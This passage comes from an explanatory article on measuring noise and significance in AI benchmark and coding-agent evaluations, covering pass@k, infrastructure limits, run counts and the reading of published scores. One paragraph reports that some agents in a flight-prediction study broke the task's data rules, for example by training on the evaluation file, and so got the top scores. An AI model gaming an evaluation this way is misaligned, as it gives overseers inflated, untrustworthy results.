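| Share of the right files found, when it answered | 0.517 | 0.426 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The sampled answers were slightly worse, but the agent gave more than three times as many.

Temperatures well above 1 can keep an agent from solving any tasks, because one malformed command can end the attempt. Roush and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent. At a temperature of 1.0, the choice of rule for removing unlikely tokens made little difference. On 50 tasks with up to 500 steps each, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 46% with top-p at 0.9 and 52% with top-nσ. At 1.5, it solved none with top-p and 52% with top-nσ.

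Many researchers nevertheless run coding agents at temperature 0. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which tests an agent for fixing software issues, runs three models this way to reduce randomness and describes the setting as common practice. It runs its two GPT-5.4 models at the default temperature because their interfaces have no temperature control. The recommended temperature is a better choice for open models, since 0 doesn't reduce the noise and can lower a model's score by a third or more.

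### Solving a task once or every time

Averages over 500 tasks don't show how often an agent solves a task on one attempt and fails it on another. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from their ten runs.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, T = 1.0 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, T = 0.2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

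The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in some but not all of five attempts. This share is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2.

Retrying helped most at a temperature of 0. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym scored 24.9 points higher on pass@5 than on pass@1. It solved 35% of tasks with one attempt and about 60% with at least one of five attempts, even though the attempts were supposed to be identical. The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic measures, but pass@5 and pass^5 differ by more. For DeepSWE-preview, that gap is 37.4 points.

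Running agents more times can change which one looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as updating records. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on pass@1, at 58.3%, and second on pass^20, at 46.9%.

The pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the study raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts therefore counts as 0.36 instead of 0. This method gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.8%. The unbiased estimate is 8.7%, the share of tasks (44) on which it passed all 20 attempts.

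### Why some agents are steadier than others

Smaller benchmarks make agent scores noisier. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents three times each on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The mini-swe-agent runs used a temperature of 0, and Claude Code doesn't let users set the temperature.

| Agent | Verified, three runs | Standard deviation | Pro, three runs | Standard deviation |
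|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0, 75.5, 75.5 | 0.9 | 55, 56, 52 | 2.1 |
| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0, 71.5, 74.0 | 1.3 | 55, 49, 52 | 3.0 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 78.0, 71.5, 76.0 | 3.3 | 60, 64, 56 | 4.0 |
| mini-swe-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.0, 70.5, 66.0 | 2.9 | 47, 41, 47 | 3.5 |

These figures are consistent with the larger study. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies about 2.4 points on 200 similar tasks and 3.4 on 100. Averaging the variances in the table gives standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.2 points. The individual entries are less reliable, because a standard deviation from three runs is typically off by about half. The table therefore doesn't establish that Claude Code's scores vary less between runs than the other agents' scores.

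In Aggarwal and colleagues' computer-use results, by contrast, retrying gained almost nothing. On 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort had a pass@1 of 87.2% and a pass@5 of 88.0%. Its scores with partial credit were 87.6% in one run and 91.6% in each of the other four.

The scores varied little between runs because the agent solved 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none. It solved each of the other two in four of the five runs. A task with success probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, which is 0.16 for each of those two and close to zero for the rest. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The measured figure was 1.8 because both failures fell in the same run. If every task had an 87.2% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points.

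A model that performs strongly on a benchmark therefore tends to have steady scores, but its scores can become less steady on harder tasks. The same model at the same effort scored 68.2% on OSWorld 2.0, so there may be many more tasks that it solves only sometimes. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on realistic work, chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to run five times. Of 32 test cases, GLM-5.1 passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

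### Repeating a single task

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of the noise, but a team that uses an agent for one job is exposed to all of it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the code for a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve its predictions. They ran three agents on two models, 52 times for each of the six pairings.

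The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above an on-time one. The starting code scored 0.715, and the six pairings averaged between 0.736 and 0.746. Runs of the same pairing had a median standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

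Nearly all of this variation came from the agents' work. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by at most about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked.

A team that only wants one good program can still benefit from a few attempts. Keeping the best of three, as judged on data the agents could see, raised the median score on hidden data by 0.0081. But the team has to check the winner, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation file. Those ten included the seven highest scores.

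### Memory, time limits and other infrastructure

An agent installs packages and runs tests inside a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how those limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold at six resource levels.

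| Resources per container | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the benchmark's specification | 5.8% | baseline |
| up to three times the specification | 2.1% | within noise |
| unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

At the strictest setting, the system guaranteed each container the specified amount of memory and killed it if it used more, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end an attempt. Raising the limit to three times the specification prevented most of these crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

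Beyond three times, the extra resources let the agent solve more tasks. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, while a model that implements the mathematics itself can still succeed. The resource setting can therefore favour one model's approach over another's.

Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If those runs were as noisy as Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, the difference would have a standard error of about 1 point, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

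Time limits can matter more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts caused more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another. A longer limit closed the gap, so the standard test had mostly measured which scaffold was faster.

Some of that time is lost for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) identifies slow model servers and shared network connections as two causes on Terminal-Bench 2. Nearly every task needs to download packages, and tasks running on the same machine share the bandwidth. Relaxing the time and memory limits raised pass@1 by 5 to 10 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its interface slows down under heavy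 traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect.

Faster tools can also make agents slower and their results less consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds. In one case, the screenshot arrived before a "Save As" window had opened. The number of OSWorld tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, and the average task took about 10 seconds longer.

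Tasks can also change between runs, so a rerun months later may be a different test. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and in 43% of those 28, something outside the benchmark, such as a package version or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release.

### What to fix, log and repeat

The evaluator should fix the versions of the scaffold, model and packages, the model's effort level, the container image, the number of tasks that run at once, and the limits on steps, time and cost. Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed memory separately from the limit at which it is killed, with the two far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met that condition.

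Before testing any agent, the evaluator should run each task's reference solution in the same containers. If it fails, the environment is at fault. Buchanan and colleagues raised the resource limits that were too tight so that the reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed.

Repairing tasks that won't run is better than dropping them, because dropping them leaves the score on the full set uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

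Dropping crashed attempts has a similar problem. Suppose 6% of attempts crash but would have failed anyway, and 60% of the others pass. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 56.4%, and leaving them out raises it to 60%.

For each attempt, the log should hold:

- the task's name, the result and the time of day
- why the attempt ended (submission, step limit, timeout, memory kill or server error)
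- the number of steps, the tokens, the cost and the running time
- the full trajectory and the final code

Task-level results show where a difference between two agents comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a five-task comparison in which one configuration led by an average of 0.054. Its lead on a single task was 0.300, which adds 0.06 to the five-task average and so accounts for the whole gap. After three runs of each configuration, that task showed no difference and the overall lead was 0.0035.

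Saving the final code lets the evaluator grade it again without rerunning the agent, which matters when the grading is noisy. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs faster, so scores depend on timing. Regrading the same submissions gave a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.4 points between independent runs.

The evaluator should then repeat the whole benchmark, preferably on different days, so that one slow afternoon doesn't affect every run. Two runs are enough for a first estimate of the noise. If $F$ of $N$ tasks change between pass and fail, the standard deviation of a single run is about

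$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{F}{2}}$$

because a task with success probability $p$ changes with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice its variance. With 60 changes on 500 tasks, the estimate is 1.1 points. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found 113 changes on 980 tasks between two runs at a temperature of 0, which gives 0.8 points. The real noise may be higher, because the formula assumes that tasks vary independently, and in some projects several tasks changed in the same direction. One project's pass rate fell from 25% to 0%, for example.

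Repetition multiplies the cost. Prices per task from Hu and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified runs imply roughly these totals for all 500 tasks:

| Agent | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | $270 | $820 | $2,700 |
| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | $320 | $960 | $3,200 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M3 | $230 | $690 | $2,300 |
| mini-swe-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | $60 | $170 | $580 |

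Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for the 40,000 attempts by Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which they hosted themselves, or about 44 GPU hours per run of 500 tasks.

Hu and colleagues repeated only some of their experiments because running all 32 combinations of agent, benchmark and method three times would have cost about $7,500. They ran the eight unmodified agents and nine of the 24 modified versions three times each, and assumed that the other 15 were as noisy as the unmodified agents. Eight of the nine modified versions they repeated were consistent with that assumption. This shortcut suits small changes to one agent, but a new model needs its own repeated runs because its noise could be quite different.

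## Testing whether one model beats another

Two equally good models rarely get the same score on a benchmark, because both scores contain noise. Before concluding that one model is better, a tester has to estimate how large a gap noise alone could produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method, which compares the models problem by problem:

1. For each problem, average model A's samples to get a success rate $a_i$, and do the same for model B to get $b_i$.
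2. Take the difference on each problem, $d_i=b_i-a_i$.
3. Average the differences. The result, $\bar d$, equals the gap between the two scores.
4. Calculate the standard error of that average over the $N$ problems:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

The 95% interval for the gap is $\bar d$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

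Comparing problem by problem cancels much of the effect of difficulty. The size of the benefit depends on $r$, the correlation between the models' results across problems:

$$\text{SE}^2=\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B$$

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. At these correlations, if two models have equal standard errors, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference between their scores by 16% to 45%. An unpaired comparison would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many problems to reach the same standard error.

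### One run each

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 30 problems once. A solves 20 and B solves 23, a gap of 10 percentage points.

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 18 | 2 |
| A failed | 5 | 5 |

The difference is +1 on five problems, −1 on two and zero on the other 23. The mean difference has a standard error of 8.8 points, compared with 11.8 if the tester ignored the pairing. The 95% interval runs from −7 to +27 points, so B could be much better than A or somewhat worse.

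An exact test is safer with so few problems. Only the seven problems that one model solved and the other failed carry any information about which is better. If the models had the same success probability on every problem, each of the seven would be equally likely to have been solved by A or by B. The chance that B solved five or more of them would then be (21 + 7 + 1)/128, or 0.227. Doubling it, because A could have led instead, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.45, so such models would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time.

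The 1.96 rule gives too small a p-value here, about 0.25 for the same data, because it assumes that the average difference follows a normal distribution. This error can change whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. If B had solved five problems that A failed and A had solved none that B failed, the rule would give 0.016 and the exact test 0.06.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against approximations based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of a single model's score on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

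If each model runs once on 30 problems and A solves none that B misses, B must solve at least six that A misses to pass the exact test at the 5% level, which is a 20-point gap. If A solves two that B misses, B must solve at least ten that A misses, a 27-point gap.

### Sixty-four samples each

Now suppose each model has 64 samples per problem, and the averages are again 66.7% and 76.7%. By the variance formula for repeated samples, sampling noise gives the gap a standard error of at most 1.4 points. The gap is about seven times that, so B is almost certainly better on these 30 problems.

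Whether B would also lead on 30 new problems depends on how the gap is spread over the old ones. Here are two ways to get the same 10 points:

| B's passes compared with A's, out of 64 | Standard error for new problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 more on 12 problems, equal on 18 | 2.3 points | 5.5 to 14.5 |
| 56 more on 5 problems, 44 fewer on 2, equal on 23 | 7.2 points | −4.1 to 24.1 |

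If model B is moderately better on many problems, it will probably be better on similar new ones. But if the gap comes from a handful of problems, a new contest might not contain any like them, and taking more samples on the old problems can't show whether B would still be better.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,920 samples from each model as independent. This gives a standard error of 1.4 points in both rows, which is reasonable for a claim about these 30 problems but far too small for one about contest mathematics in general. Miller's method avoids this mistake by averaging each problem's samples first, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does so by keeping all the samples for a question together when it resamples the data.

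### Related problems and more than two models

Miller's basic formula assumes that the problems are unrelated. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages, so the differences tend to rise and fall together within a group. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

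Correcting for grouped questions can greatly increase the standard error. Miller found that it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 for a single model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two newer benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of a school math problem from one template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects. Forty tasks drawn from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

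The correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. Qiu instead estimates the effect from earlier results. Data from ten public SWE-bench submissions usually predicted it to within 3% for a typical new submission, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

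Comparing more than two models creates more chances for a false winner. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one falsely significant difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%.

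Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three after. A leaderboard that ranks such models one to six therefore implies many differences that the data don't support.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester can estimate the number of runs in advance. If one run of either system has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The measured gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

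$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a typical $\sigma$ is 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or nine runs per system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same two figures. At the price of Claude Code runs with Sonnet 4.6, nine runs of each system would cost about $4,900, and 36 about $19,000.

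The same formula gives these plans for other benchmarks, using the values of $\sigma$ from the earlier planning table:

| Benchmark | $\sigma$ (points) | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (30 problems) | 6 | 6 | 23 | 142 | 565 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 142 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agents) | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

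If the older system already has a large number of runs, its average adds almost no noise to the comparison, so the new system needs only about half as many runs as it would if both systems were run equally often. Detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified then takes five runs of the new system instead of nine.

Using too few runs also exaggerates the gains that researchers do find. With one run per agent and $\sigma$ = 1.5, a true 2-point gain would reach significance only about 16% of the time, because the measured gap would have to be at least 4.2 points, more than twice the real one.

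The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A tester who estimates it from two or three runs needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, and one run gives no estimate. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normal and that both systems are equally noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their 12 agent configurations for normality and 11 passed, although ten runs per configuration are too few for a strict test.

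Its biggest omission is the choice of problems. Nine runs can detect a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but not necessarily on other tasks like them. Miller's formula for the number of problems covers both kinds of uncertainty:

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+v_A/n+v_B/n)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the models' average sampling variances on one problem, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from problem to problem. Miller uses $\omega^2$ = 1/9 as a plausible value. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 969 problems even with no sampling noise. With the same value and nine runs per agent, the smallest gap reliably detectable with 500 tasks is about 4.6 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 4.2. The difference between two versions of the same agent probably varies less from task to task, which would make $\omega^2$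 smaller and the test more sensitive.

Repeated samples are still very useful in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when two models are compared on the same questions, sampling noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Miller gives a consistent example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, where going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5. More samples could lower it only to 6.6.

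Lowering the temperature does not replace drawing more samples. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, greedy decoding removes the sampling noise but triples the variance from the choice of problems.

### The 2025 training methods, tested again

In early 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning to improve small reasoning models and reported gains on AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models with the same software and hardware, using ten runs each on AIME and AMC and three on larger benchmarks. They tuned the decoding settings for each method.

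One retest compared R1-Distill-1.5B with several models that other groups had trained further from it. On AIME 2024, all the gains fell within the run-to-run variation in R1-Distill-1.5B's own scores. The OpenRS developers, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement.

This comparison is too strict because it compares averages with the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so a model can be clearly better and still fall inside the range. The table shows each gain over R1-Distill-1.5B, with its standard error in brackets, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues published.

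| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (2.9) | +0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

DeepScaleR is the only model that leads by more than three standard errors on both contests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept it as a robust improvement. They describe FastCuRL's gains as modest and say they did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, though its 4.7-point lead there, with a standard error of 2.0, is borderline. STILL-3's lead on AIME 2024 would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is one of 14 and nearly disappears on AIME 2025.

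All seven gains in each column also share one baseline, so a baseline score that is low by chance inflates all of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured R1-Distill-1.5B at 28.7% on AIME 2024, while Sun and colleagues got 31.2% from 64 runs at slightly different settings. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, every gain in that column shrinks by about 2.5 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also concede that reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a base model instead of a reasoning model. Several methods gave significant gains over the base model, especially on MATH-500 and two other large benchmarks, but these gains were usually smaller than those from ordinary instruction training. The main exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which beat the instruction-trained version of its base model on five of six benchmarks, including AIME 2025, where it scored 15.7% against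 7.3%.

Some gains were specific to one contest. LIMR raised its 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but scored 7.8% on AIME 2025, below the base model's 8.7%. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to the older benchmark.

Training on worked solutions written by a stronger model produced the most robust gains. OpenThinker, trained this way from an instruction-trained Qwen model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the original model.

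### Noise from training

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data and in the outputs the model samples while it learns, so two runs of the same recipe produce models with different success probabilities. Drawing more test samples measures each model more precisely but doesn't show how good another model from the same recipe would be.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Its method trains a model for only ten steps on a single problem, without the answer, to be more confident in its own next tokens. Across 16 training runs that differed only in their seed, the models' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks differed by as much as a factor of two.

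Gao and colleagues based their conclusions on at least 16 runs for this reason. For their final results, however, they favoured a training temperature that produced more variable models because its peaks were higher, and they reported peak performance. The best of 16 runs of the same method scores, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A peak score can fairly describe one model, but it overstates what the method usually achieves and isn't comparable with a single run of a rival method.

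Training noise can also reverse a ranking. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new reinforcement-learning method, Cue-GRPO, with the established GRPO on AIME over three training seeds. Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's with the first seed, 1.0 higher with the second and 0.5 lower with the third. The paper's main experiment uses the second seed. With 256 samples per problem, sampling noise in each score is at most about 0.3 points, so most of the variation probably comes from training. At pass@256, Cue-GRPO led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

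*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, found a larger effect. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three runs that differed only in their seed, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had tested. The repeat runs invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

Training noise can be small, though. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points between seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard LiveCodeBench problems, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points between seeds, and the new method led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs of runs. The noise differs so much between training recipes that researchers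 have to measure it for their own.

With $m$ training runs, $n$ test runs of each resulting model and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ between the models' true scores, the standard error of a method's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 3 points and $\sigma$ is 6, as on AIME. One trained model with 64 test runs has a standard error of 3.1 points, and unlimited testing would only reduce it to 3.0. With the same number of test outputs split across four trained models, at 16 test runs each, their mean score has a standard error of 1.7.

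To test whether one training method beats another, each training run should count as one observation. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this in comparing its method, VEP-RL, with DAPO, using three seeds for each. VEP-RL's gains over DAPO were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15. Three values give a poor estimate of the spread, so the multiplier for the 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points, which excludes zero.

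Smaller leads need the same check. The main mathematics table in *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 70.2% over six benchmarks for the paper's method and 68.6% for the best rival, with 16 samples per problem and no error bars. The standard error of that 1.6-point gap from sampling alone is probably about half a point, so the lead is larger than sampling noise alone would explain. If each method's average also varied by half a point between training runs, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the lead, based on one run of each method, would no longer be significant.

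## Reading and reporting a published score

Most readers of a results table can't rerun the models in it, so they have to infer how each score was produced from its label, its footnotes and sometimes its decimals. A published score may come from a single sampled run, an average over several samples, a greedy run, or a procedure that draws many samples and submits one answer.

### Votes and best-of-many scores

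In a majority vote, also called consensus or cons@k, the tester draws $k$ samples, finds the most common final answer and grades only that answer. In best-of-many selection, the tester uses a scoring model or a set of tests to pick which sample to submit.

Both can score far above pass@1. For example, the invented model from the discussion of sample sizes solves 15 of 30 contest problems 95% of the time, nine 50% of the time and six 5% of the time. Suppose the right answer is its most common one on the nine middle problems, but some wrong answer is more common on the six hard ones.

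| Procedure | Expected score | Sampling noise (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled run | 63.5% | 6.0 points |
| Average of 64 samples per problem | 63.5% | 0.75 points |
| One greedy run | depends on the likeliest tokens | none in principle |
| Majority vote over 64 samples | about 80% | small |
| Best of 64, picked by a scoring model | 63.5% if it picks at random, 99% if it never errs | depends on the scoring model |

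A vote picks the right answer when that answer is more common than any single wrong one, which can happen even if the model is right well under 50% of the time. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote over 64 samples almost always picks the right answer. If it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the same vote succeeds only about 5% of the time. Voting therefore pushes each problem's success probability towards 0 or 1.

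Voting also requires that software can tell whether two answers match. This works for AIME's whole-number answers but not for code, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. Systems that write code usually choose an answer by running tests instead.

A score's decimals can help show how it was computed. One run or one vote over 30 problems can only give a multiple of 3.33 points, such as 73.3% or 76.7%. A score of 74.4% must therefore average several runs, and the smallest number that fits is three (67 of 90 attempts).

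### Three scores for o1

That 74.4% comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME in three ways and also reported results from two of them for its other models.

| Procedure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote over 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
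| Best of 1,000, picked by a learned scoring function | not given | not given | 93% |

On one 15-problem exam, o1's three scores are 11.1, 12.5 and 13.9 problems. OpenAI labelled the results properly, with solid bars for pass@1 and shaded extensions for the vote. But the announcement's opening sentence places o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, a rank based on the 13.9 score. The pass@1 score of 11.1 is the closer comparison because a student takes the exam once.

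The text also gives GPT-4o an average of 12%, which matches neither figure in the table.

Voting helped less on GPQA Diamond, where it raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. Each question has only four options, so wrong answers can't scatter as widely as they do on AIME. On biology, voting scored lower than pass@1, at 68.4% against 69.2%, but the difference is only about a seventh of a question. GPQA Diamond has 19 biology questions, so one round of voting can score 13 of 19 (68.4%) or 14 of 19 (73.7%) but nothing in between.

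The same arithmetic suggests that OpenAI's table, which lists 78.0% for o1 and 78.3% for o1-preview, probably contains a mistake. There are 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions, so the vote scores by subject add up to 155 of 198 for o1 (78.3%) and 147 for o1-preview (74.2%). The 78.3% listed for o1-preview looks like o1's score in the wrong column, and o1-preview probably didn't beat o1.

The announcement also reports the effect of selecting which programs to submit. A version of o1 trained further on programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It generated many candidate programs and chose which to submit using public tests, tests it had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model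 scored 362.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini with a chart of AIME 2025 scores that appeared to show both models beating OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures behind the dispute that followed.

| Model | pass@1 | Majority vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
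| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in the chart |

An OpenAI employee pointed out on X that xAI was comparing its models' scores from voting with a rival's pass@1 score. Grok 3 leads o3-mini by 6.7 points (two problems) with voting, but trails it by 9.3 points (nearly three problems) on pass@1. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models.

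Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. OpenAI's o1 chart did include majority-vote scores, but it compared OpenAI's own models and showed both majority-vote and single-attempt scores for each.

The pass@1 scores are also uncertain. Abdin and colleagues later averaged 50 runs of o3-mini on the same contest and got 82.5%, so Grok 3 mini was probably about level with it. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench without extra samples. xAI had a reasonable case for the smaller model, but the voted scores obscured it.

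It is harder to tell one attempt from many when a product combines several solutions internally. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a "Contemplating" mode that generates solutions, refines them over several rounds, combines them and returns one answer. Scoring only that answer gives a fair pass@1 for the mode as a product, but the score isn't comparable with the pass@1 of a model that writes one chain of working unless the table also gives the cost.

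### What developers disclose now

Developers' method notes are more detailed than they were in 2025, but no two cover the same things.

| Model tested | Samples per problem | Settings | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 on two benchmarks, an unstated number on other small ones | Google's default sampling | mostly the rivals' own reports |
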